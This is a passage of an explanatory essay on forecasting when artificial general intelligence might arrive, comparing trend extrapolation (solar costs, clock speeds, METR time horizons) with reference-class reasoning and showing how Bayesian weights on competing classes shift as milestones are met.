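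Many of these were scenarios, which explore what would follow from certain policies, rather than predictions. But the errors were all in the same direction, and Way and colleagues trace them to assumptions in the models. Modellers often set a minimum for solar costs, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it. They also capped how quickly countries could install panels.

Social pressure may have contributed. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper* that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar costs had already fallen that fast. An AI specialist who extrapolates a steep trend to predict a date may face the same reaction, though in a field full of enthusiasts, social pressure could also encourage predictions of rapid progress.

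A forecaster who projected solar's long-run decline of about 10% a year would also have been too cautious about the 2010s, but by much less than the modellers. One published forecast did this in 2010, using Wright's law, and was far more accurate than any of the official projections of the time. A 2021 study by Meng and colleagues, cited in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, found that experience curves had predicted the costs of energy technologies, not just solar, better than experts had.

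### Why processor speeds stopped rising

Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, also rose exponentially for decades. A pattern called Dennard scaling made this possible. According to the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012), each generation of smaller transistors in principle let designers double a chip's complexity and raise its clock speed without using more power. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* reports that forecasters expected desktop processors to run at around 30 gigahertz by 2010.

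In October 2004 Intel cancelled its planned 4-gigahertz Pentium. A company spokesman told InternetNews that Intel could make the chip but would need more resources to produce it in high volume (*Intel Abandons 4GHz Pentium Plans*). Faster chips ran too hot and used too much power, so Intel and AMD turned to processors with two cores. Ten years later, Intel announced a chip with a base speed of 4 gigahertz, only slightly faster than its fastest chip of 2004.

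The causes were physical and economic. Designers had controlled power use by lowering the voltage, but they had difficulty going below about one volt. They had also thinned the insulating layer inside each transistor, but current leaks through it once it is less than about seven atoms thick, according to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026). The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) says that power use had reached a level at which further increases made doubtful economic sense.

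A forecaster looking only at past clock speeds would have seen little sign of this, but engineers knew about it. In 2001, Patrick Gelsinger of Intel warned of "fundamental power limitations" in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* and urged the industry to look for other ways to improve its products. Here the inside view was better than the trend because specialists could name the obstacle and explain why it was close. The solar modellers, by contrast, had assumed a minimum cost for which Way and colleagues know of no evidence.

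Chips continued to improve in other ways. Intel's 2014 processor had about 1.4 billion transistors, compared with 125 million in the 2004 one, and used less power. That is a doubling about every three years, which is slower than Moore's law. A forecaster who used transistor counts to predict what computers could do would have been much less wrong than one who used clock speeds. AI also has several measures of progress, and one could stall while the others continue to improve.

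### How often do trends jump?

Progress can also jump ahead of its trend. In a 2020 review of several dozen technological trends, AI Impacts found ten events that each advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at the earlier pace. The first nuclear weapons did this for the energy released per kilogram of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable did it for the speed of sending a message across the ocean. The review also found about 50 smaller or less certain jumps. The researchers looked for trends that might contain jumps, so a typical technology should have fewer.

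Jumps this large are rare enough that steady progress is the better default for the next few years, but they justify leaving some probability for AGI arriving well ahead of the trend. Several came from a new principle, such as nuclear fission. Forecasters who think AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough usually expect it later for that reason, but progress could be sudden if someone found the missing idea.

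### AI's time horizon and capabilities index

The most widely used trend in AI is the trend in METR's time horizon. METR gives a model a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve drops to one half.

In February 2026 the leading model's 50% horizon was about 12 hours. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but estimates based on more recent models put the doubling time at around four months. A four-month doubling time would mean eightfold growth in a year, compared with a little over threefold at seven months. The faster estimate comes from a shorter record, so Farmer and Lafond's results would suggest trusting it less, unless the way companies develop AI has permanently changed.

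METR considers its measurements above about 16 hours unreliable because too few of its current tasks are that long. Adding longer tasks would be expensive and slow. Timing people on 100 tasks of 2,000 hours each would mean paying for a hundred years of work and waiting at least a year for the results. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI systems often reach the top scores on leading tests within two years of a test's release, and that test questions sometimes end up in training data. A forecaster may therefore be unable to check a long extrapolation, even if it is correct.

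The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, partly avoids this problem by combining scores on many tests into a single scale, so new tests can replace old ones that become too easy. The best score has been rising by about 15 points a year and stood at about 161 in mid-2026. But the points have no meaning outside the scale, so a forecaster can predict that the best model will gain another 60 points in four years without being able to look up what a model with 221 points could do. METR's measure is attractive mainly because it uses hours of human work, which are easier to interpret.

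### From 12 hours to a working year

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the 50% horizon will reach 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. Growing from 12 hours to 2,000 takes about 7.4 doublings. Counting from February 2026, that is about 30 months if each doubling takes four months, or 52 if each takes seven. The table adds two other thresholds.

| 50% time horizon | Doublings from 12 hours | Date if each takes four months | Date if each takes seven months |
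|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours (a working month) | 3.7 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 7.4 | August 2028 | June 2030 |
| 20,000 hours (ten working years) | 10.7 | September 2029 | May 2032 |

A small change in the doubling time also has a large effect on the forecast. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in about 22 months. If each takes 10% more time, it gets there in about 41 months. Forecasters disagree about which is more likely. Those who expect the trend to speed up argue that a model able to plan and correct its mistakes over a month-long project has most of the skills it needs for a year-long one.

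Farmer and Lafond's findings suggest that the uncertainty is wider still. In their data, technologies that improved faster also fluctuated more from year to year, and DNA sequencing, which improved fastest, fluctuated by far the most. AI's horizon is growing faster than sequencing costs fell, even with a doubling time of seven months. If the same relationship holds for AI, their formula with seven years of data gives a typical error of a factor of about 20 by June 2030. The horizon could then easily be 100 hours or 40,000 hours instead of 2,000. This is only a rough guide, because it applies a pattern in the costs of other technologies to a test of AI, and METR's results have so far stayed closer to their trend than the pattern implies.

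### Why this is not a date for AGI

The calculation gives a date for a result on METR's test, or on a longer version that does not exist yet. To turn this into a date for AGI, a forecaster has to decide which horizon counts as AGI, and no definition specifies one. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who assume AGI is distant should reconsider once AI can complete several-week software projects without help. That is a sensible warning sign, but it falls far short of LEAP's definition, which covers many occupations besides programming.

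But the table shows that the threshold alone can't explain why LEAP's superforecasters expect AGI as late as 2047. Even a horizon of ten working years would arrive by 2032 on the slower trend. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months until 2047, it would reach about 800 billion hours, or 400 million working years. Someone who accepts METR's figures and still expects AGI in the late 2040s must therefore think either that the trend will slow down a lot or that AGI depends on abilities the test does not measure. Both views are reasonable, but they need different evidence.

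Some forecasters have switched to a measure with a clearer endpoint. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues now rely most on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies to predict when a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently doubles programmers' speed, that the gain over normal speed doubles every five months, and that the milestone corresponds to working 20 times as fast. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

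But the current speed-up is much harder to measure than a test score. A METR study found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as fast on average. The same calculation gives 33 months with a starting speed-up of 1.2 and 13 months with a starting speed-up of 4. Automating programming would also not be AGI by most definitions.

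#### Half the time is not good enough

An employee who failed at half of her assignments would soon lose her job, so an 80% success rate is a more relevant threshold than 50%. The early version of Mythos had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of only about three hours. Reaching an 80% horizon of 2,000 hours would take 9.3 more doublings. Counting from May 2026, when METR reported the result, the trend would reach that level in mid-2029 if each doubling takes four months, or in late 2031 if each takes seven.

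Many jobs require a success rate far above 80%. If a model is equally likely to go wrong in each hour of a task, a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours corresponds to about 640 hours at 80% success and only 29 hours at 99%. How much this matters depends on whether anyone can catch the mistakes. A programmer can run a test and ask the model to try again, so an unreliable model may still be useful to her. A surgeon's assistant or a payroll department can tolerate fewer errors. On a fast trend, though, requiring higher reliability adds a few years rather than decades, unless reliability improves much more slowly than the horizon does.

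#### Can the inputs keep growing?

If AI follows Wright's law more than Moore's, its progress will slow when the growth in spending, computing power and research slows. Two more tenfold increases in the largest technology companies' yearly investment would bring it to tens of trillions of dollars, a large share of world output. Spending therefore can't keep growing at recent rates for decades, though it could for several more years. Shortages of electricity or chip factories, or investors losing patience, might end that growth sooner, and governments could also decide to slow AI down.

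If spending levelled off, better algorithms and cheaper chips could still improve AI, but doublings of the time horizon that now take months might take a year or more. At two years each, the 7.4 doublings needed to reach a horizon of a working year would take about 15 years. A forecaster who fully accepted the past trend but thought growth in the inputs was about to stop could therefore expect that horizon only around 2040.

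Nearly everyone agrees that the curve will flatten eventually, but this helps little in predicting when. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, studied how well forecasters can estimate where an S-curve will level off and found that standard methods put the ceiling too low, sometimes even after 30% of the curve is visible. The study covered the spread of technologies such as solar panels and electric cars, so the finding may not carry over to what AI can do. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a curve is near its top just because it has been steep for a while.

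Long exponential trends are also often a series of S-curves, as *The real cost of sequencing* explains for computer chips. The trend continues only if a new method takes over before the last one levels off. The XPT team that warned about stalled AI methods described a gap between two such curves. Chip engineers usually had the next method ready, but clock speed leveled off when they didn't.

#### AI that improves AI

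Growth could also speed up if AI takes over more of the work of developing AI. Past technologies offer little guidance, because the 53 in Farmer and Lafond's study all depended on human researchers. Computer chips are the closest precedent, since engineers use computers to design them. Chips improved faster than most of the other technologies, but their progress slowed as the doubling time grew from one year to two.

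Part of any such effect may already be in the data. If AI tools helped to shorten the doubling time from seven months to four, a forecaster who projects a four-month doubling time and then adds a speed-up for AI's help counts part of that help twice. She should add more only if she expects AI's contribution to grow faster than it has so far. Even then, researchers need computing power to test their ideas and months to train a new model, so faster programming speeds up only part of the work.

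## How should a forecaster choose between conflicting reference classes?

The calendar method gives AGI about a 6% chance by 2050, whereas someone who trusts AI's measured trends could reasonably say 80%. No rule shows which reference class is right. The best a forecaster can do is choose several classes before she knows what they imply, then give more weight to those that predict AI's progress well.

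### A problem older than AI

The logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. He pointed out that everything has countless properties and therefore belongs to countless classes. One of his examples was the chance that John Smith, an Englishman of fifty with tuberculosis, will live to 61. If 80% of Englishmen of fifty live that long but only 30% of people with tuberculosis do (the numbers are invented), the statistics support two different answers, because Smith belongs to both classes.

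Narrowing the class to Englishmen of fifty with tuberculosis doesn't settle the choice, because Smith may also be a miner who has never smoked, and with enough such details he is the only member of his class. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who called this the problem of the reference class, advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. His advice fails when there are good figures for miners with tuberculosis and for non-smokers with tuberculosis, but none for non-smoking miners with tuberculosis. Neither of the first two classes is narrower than the other, and their rates may differ.

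In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argued that the problem arises under all the main theories of probability, including those that treat probability as a person's degree of belief. Many philosophers had thought it arose only for people who define probability as a frequency. In Hájek's view, a probability always depends on which facts someone takes as given. A forecaster who accepts this still has to decide which facts to use. For example, a 6% chance of AGI by 2050 may be correct given only the number of years without success, and a much higher figure may be correct given what AI systems can now do.

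*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that when statisticians make many predictions at once, purely statistical tools can keep the problem small, though they can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can check whether its predictions match outcomes in every group it cares about. AGI will arrive once at most, so forecasters can't check their predictions about it this way.

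### A few close cases or many distant ones

A narrow class contains cases that are more like the new one, but usually fewer of them. In the earlier kitchen example, the builder had finished 12 of 40 kitchens on time, and 8 of the 15 whose cabinets were already in the warehouse. Chance alone typically produces an error of about 13 percentage points with 15 cases and 7 points with 40. A national database of building projects would almost eliminate this error, but it would include bridges and hospitals, and adding more of those would not improve the estimate for a kitchen.

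A simple formula combines the two classes:

estimate = (s + k × r)/(n + k)

Here n is the number of close cases, s is how many of them succeeded, and r is the rate in the broad class. The forecaster chooses k, the number of close cases she thinks the broad rate is worth. If k is 10, the kitchen's chance is (8 + 3)/25, or 44%. She should choose a larger k if different kinds of kitchen usually have similar rates.

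Nobody has built AGI, so both n and s are zero and the formula returns r. The forecast then depends entirely on the choice of broad class, which forecasters disagree about.

### When does the outside view apply?

Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, suggested a reference class for AI during an email exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky. It included every case in which someone predicted an event and said nothing like it had ever happened. Researchers could check how many of those events occurred and how long they took.

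Yudkowsky objected that Hanson could guess the result before collecting any data. He asked why Hanson shouldn't instead use predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. He thought the outside view worked only when a forecaster could look up what happened the last dozen times people tried nearly the same thing, and he concluded that there was no outside view for the arrival of AI.

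Hanson agreed that leaving out cases because of their effect on the result could cause bias. But he thought people were too quick to treat their own problem as unique. He wrote that the inside view is so often bad that "even a crude outside view is typically ...".

Yudkowsky developed his objection in a later essay, *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*. He accepted the experimental evidence for the outside view. In one experiment, people who described exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who gave only a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. But each Christmas is much like the last, so past ones are a good guide to the next. He thought forecasters should rely on a reference class alone only when the new case resembles the old ones as closely as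 they resemble one another.

He called the alternative "reference class tennis". Three people compared self-improving AI to different things, so whatever happens, one of them can say afterwards that his comparison was right. One contributor to the forum LessWrong had put the idea in the class of beliefs in a coming new world, none of which had come true. Hanson put self-improving AI in the class of economic transitions such as the spread of farming. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would compare it to the origin of life and the beginning of human design, both of which changed the world far more than anyone would have predicted from what came before.

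Hanson replied that he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's other arguments and was not trying to end the discussion. He saw the inside and outside views as two ends of a scale, and thought the real issue was how well grounded each side's concepts were.

Hanson's own conclusions show how much a forecast can depend on the reference class. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he used the history of growth to argue that another abrupt transition might be close, and suggested that human-level machine intelligence could cause it. But according to AI Impacts, he has also said that human-level AI is probably at least a century away, partly because the recent AI boom looked to him like earlier ones.

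Yudkowsky's test is a good one, and none of the classes for AGI's arrival clearly passes it. An AI system's score next year on a familiar benchmark comes much closer to passing, which is one reason short extrapolations work better than long ones. A class can also pass because its members have little in common. The adoption lags that Fink and colleagues measured range from two years to 75, so AGI might well fit among them, but a class that broad supports almost any forecast.

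However, the test doesn't give a forecaster a number. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and make weak, vague predictions, for example that some AI will eventually improve itself very rapidly. When a reader pressed him for a date, he said his probabilities peaked 20 to 40 years ahead and had a long tail. He gave no calculation, so his date was no easier to check than one from a doubtful reference class.

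### Kokotajlo's case for dropping the phrase

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo recommended that people stop using the terms "outside view" and "inside view". Two years earlier, in a summary of research on superforecasting, he had advised using the outside view much more. He now thought people used the phrase for too many things, including trend extrapolation, deferring to surveys, averaging several models, and the feeling that a prediction sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class.

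Evidence from forecasting tournaments and planning experiments supports some of these methods more than others. Suppose someone says that AI researchers are optimistic and adds ten years to their forecasts. She may be right, but she chose the ten years by intuition and probably hasn't looked for biases in the other direction. Calling this adjustment the outside view makes it seem better tested than it is.

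Kokotajlo still wanted people to use reference classes, and cited Davidson's four as a proper example, but he asked people to name the method they were using. In his terms, the XPT teams that discounted experts' optimism were correcting for bias, and those that cited Metaculus were deferring to other people. The comparison between AI and the arrival of humans is an analogy, which requires fewer cases and less similarity than a reference class does.

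More exact names help other people ask for the right evidence, but they don't prevent reference class tennis, because a forecaster can still choose a convenient set of cases and correctly call it a reference class. A reader of *Model Combination and Adjustment* discusses a smaller change, which is to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". A forecaster who does this at least acknowledges that other classes were available.

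### The best defence of base rates

A detailed story about AGI can be convincing and improbable at the same time. Suppose a scenario requires six developments, each with an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. Every step seems likely, but the chance of all six is only 26%. Sceptical stories have the same weakness. Someone who expects AGI after 2080 because larger models will stop improving, investors will leave and the next idea will take decades also needs several things to happen. (AGI could arrive by a route that neither story describes, so the 26% is the chance of that scenario and not of AGI.)

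Base rates help because they make a forecaster ask whether her evidence is strong enough to justify the difference between her forecast and the historical rate. That question is useful even if the reference class is a poor one, because a better class would only change the size of the difference.

A class with a simple boundary is also hard to manipulate. *Meta question here*, a LessWrong comment, uses the example of cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. Cryonics looks hopeless in the class of things people have believed would let them live for more than 200 years, which includes the alchemists' elixir of life. Supporters might prefer the class of medical treatments based on accepted scientific theory. Nobody disputes that they hope to live longer, but deciding whether cryonics belongs in the medical class requires the same judgment that the base rate was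 supposed to check.

The simple boundary has a cost, however, because it ignores the science even if the science is sound.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested collecting past disagreements in which one side relied on a loose base rate and counting how often each side was right. That would be better evidence than the examples either man gave. Mullins's study of technology forecasts is a partial substitute. In it, extrapolation did better than models, though both failed more often than they succeeded.

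### Choosing and combining classes

A forecaster should choose reference classes that match the event she is forecasting before she considers any base rates. The spread of electricity, for example, is no guide to when AGI will first exist.

A forecaster should write down her reference classes before working out what they imply. This is hard to do honestly for AI because people in the debate already know that early researchers were too optimistic and that recent test scores have risen quickly. She can reduce the bias by using a simple rule to decide which cases belong in each class, counting failures as well as successes, and letting someone who disagrees with her choose one of the classes. She should not use a class that she would have rejected if it had given the opposite answer.

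Kahneman recommended using more than one class. In an interview quoted in *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), he gave the example of a new film, which a forecaster could compare with the director's earlier films or with others in the same genre. He deferred to Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford expert on the method, and thought Flyvbjerg would advise looking at the statistics for several classes. The forecast is probably about right if they roughly agree, and the forecaster needs to think more if they don't.

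Reference classes for AGI give conflicting forecasts, so a forecaster needs to find where their assumptions differ. The calendar method treats the coming years much like any others since 1956, while a trend forecast assumes that spending, computing power and research will keep growing. Evidence about whether that growth can continue is therefore more useful than another list of past inventions.

Several classes may also share much of the same information. Failed AI predictions, AI winters and stalled methods all come from one history. A forecaster who treats them as three classes that each give 6%, and averages them with a trend class that gives 80%, gets 24.5%, but she gets 43% if she treats them as one class. Sarma and colleagues say AGI forecasting relies on a narrow set of methods, and recommend bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology. They also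 want people independent of the AI companies to test the most influential models.

The last rule is to adjust the weights as results come in. Kokotajlo criticises forecasters who combine methods using intuitive weights and then attribute the approach to Tetlock. Intuition is hard to avoid when choosing the starting weights, but forecasters can use later results to correct them.

### An illustrative calculation

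All the weights and probabilities in this example are for illustration. Suppose a forecaster has two classes. The slow class gives AGI a 6% chance by 2050 and the trend class gives it 80%. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the slow class is the better guide and a 20% chance that the trend class is. Her forecast is then

0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 80% = 20.8%

or about 21%.

Before seeing any more results, she chooses a milestone and works out how likely each class makes it. (The calendar method can't supply such a figure, since it covers only AGI, so her slow class has to include some view of AI's progress on the way there.) The slow class gives the milestone a 2.3% chance and the trend class gives it 30%. The milestone is then reached on time. By Bayes' rule, the new weight on the trend class is

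(0.2 × 30%)/(0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2.3%) = 77%

This one result triples her forecast for AGI by 2050, from 21% to about 63%. Even under the trend class, the milestone had less than an even chance, but her forecast rises this much because the result was 13 times as likely under that class as under the slow one. Had AI missed the milestone, her forecast would have fallen only to 17%, because a miss was likely under both classes.

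The starting weights still make a large difference after the result.

| Starting weight on the trend class | AGI by 2050, before the milestone | Weight after the milestone | AGI by 2050, after the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 41% | 36% |
| 20% | 21% | 77% | 63% |
| 50% | 43% | 93% | 75% |

#### Picking the milestone afterwards

The calculation is valid only if she chose the milestone in advance. Suppose instead that there were ten independent milestones, each with the same probabilities as before, and AI reached one of them. If she looks back and counts only the milestone AI reached, she gets 63% again.

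The full record contains exactly one success in ten. That outcome has a 19% chance under the slow class and a 12% chance under the trend class, where we would expect about three successes. The trend class's weight therefore falls from 20% to 14%. The forecast for AGI by 2050 falls slightly, to 16%, although the success had first seemed to triple it.

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to decide in advance which developments would make them reconsider. For example, they say that if AI systems substantially automated more than half of AI research, the assumptions behind late AGI dates would need revising. A forecaster can likewise decide in advance which developments would change the weight she gives each reference class, as long as she also records the developments that don't happen.

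#### Counting one surprise several times

Treating related milestones as independent can also exaggerate the shift. If the four AI results in the XPT count as a single surprise, they were about two and a half times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', compared with 65 times as likely if they were independent. Suppose the forecaster's two classes had differed by the same factors. Starting again from 21%, she would move to 35% if she treated the results as one surprise and to 76% if she treated them as four. The results were closely related, so the true figure is probably much closer to 35%.

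She also has to decide whether a class that predicts test scores well will predict AGI well. If she thinks there is only an even chance that the milestone is relevant to AGI, she should move roughly half as far, from 21% to about 42% instead of 63%. No formula can determine that chance, and a reasonable sceptic could put it much lower.

### Does skill in politics carry over to AI?

Superforecasters built their track records on many short-range questions and could learn from each result. Forecasters of AGI have had no results to learn from, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

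Some forecasting skill should carry over from other subjects, such as keeping probabilities consistent, avoiding extreme confidence and revising forecasts in proportion to new evidence. Between 2022 and 2026, superforecasters roughly doubled the probability they gave to AGI by the late 2040s. This is consistent with shifting weight towards the reference classes that had predicted better, but it doesn't show that they had weighted the classes well in 2022.

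Skill at choosing a reference class probably carries over less well, because it depends on knowing which similarities matter. A well-read generalist can judge whether one border dispute resembles another, but judging whether language models will stall for the same reasons as 1980s expert systems takes more technical knowledge. In the long-range study by Tetlock and colleagues, specialist knowledge helped with questions about nuclear weapons but not with questions about borders. AGI looks more like the nuclear questions, though AI specialists have no record of dating AGI correctly either. A general preference for reference classes in which change is slow could also explain why the XPT's superforecasters did worse than its experts on AI but better on green technology.

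Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay proposed putting the forecasters themselves in a reference class, that of intelligent people reasoning about subjects that give them no feedback. The reader wrote that such people often hold contradictory views with great confidence, and thought a larger and more diverse community of researchers might help. Yudkowsky doubted it, because without feedback a community can't tell which of its members has made progress.

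Milestones provide some feedback, though only about the years before AGI. Specialists could propose reference classes and explain which similarities matter, and superforecasters could use each class to estimate the probability of milestones over the next two or three years. Both groups could then check their forecasts long before 2050.
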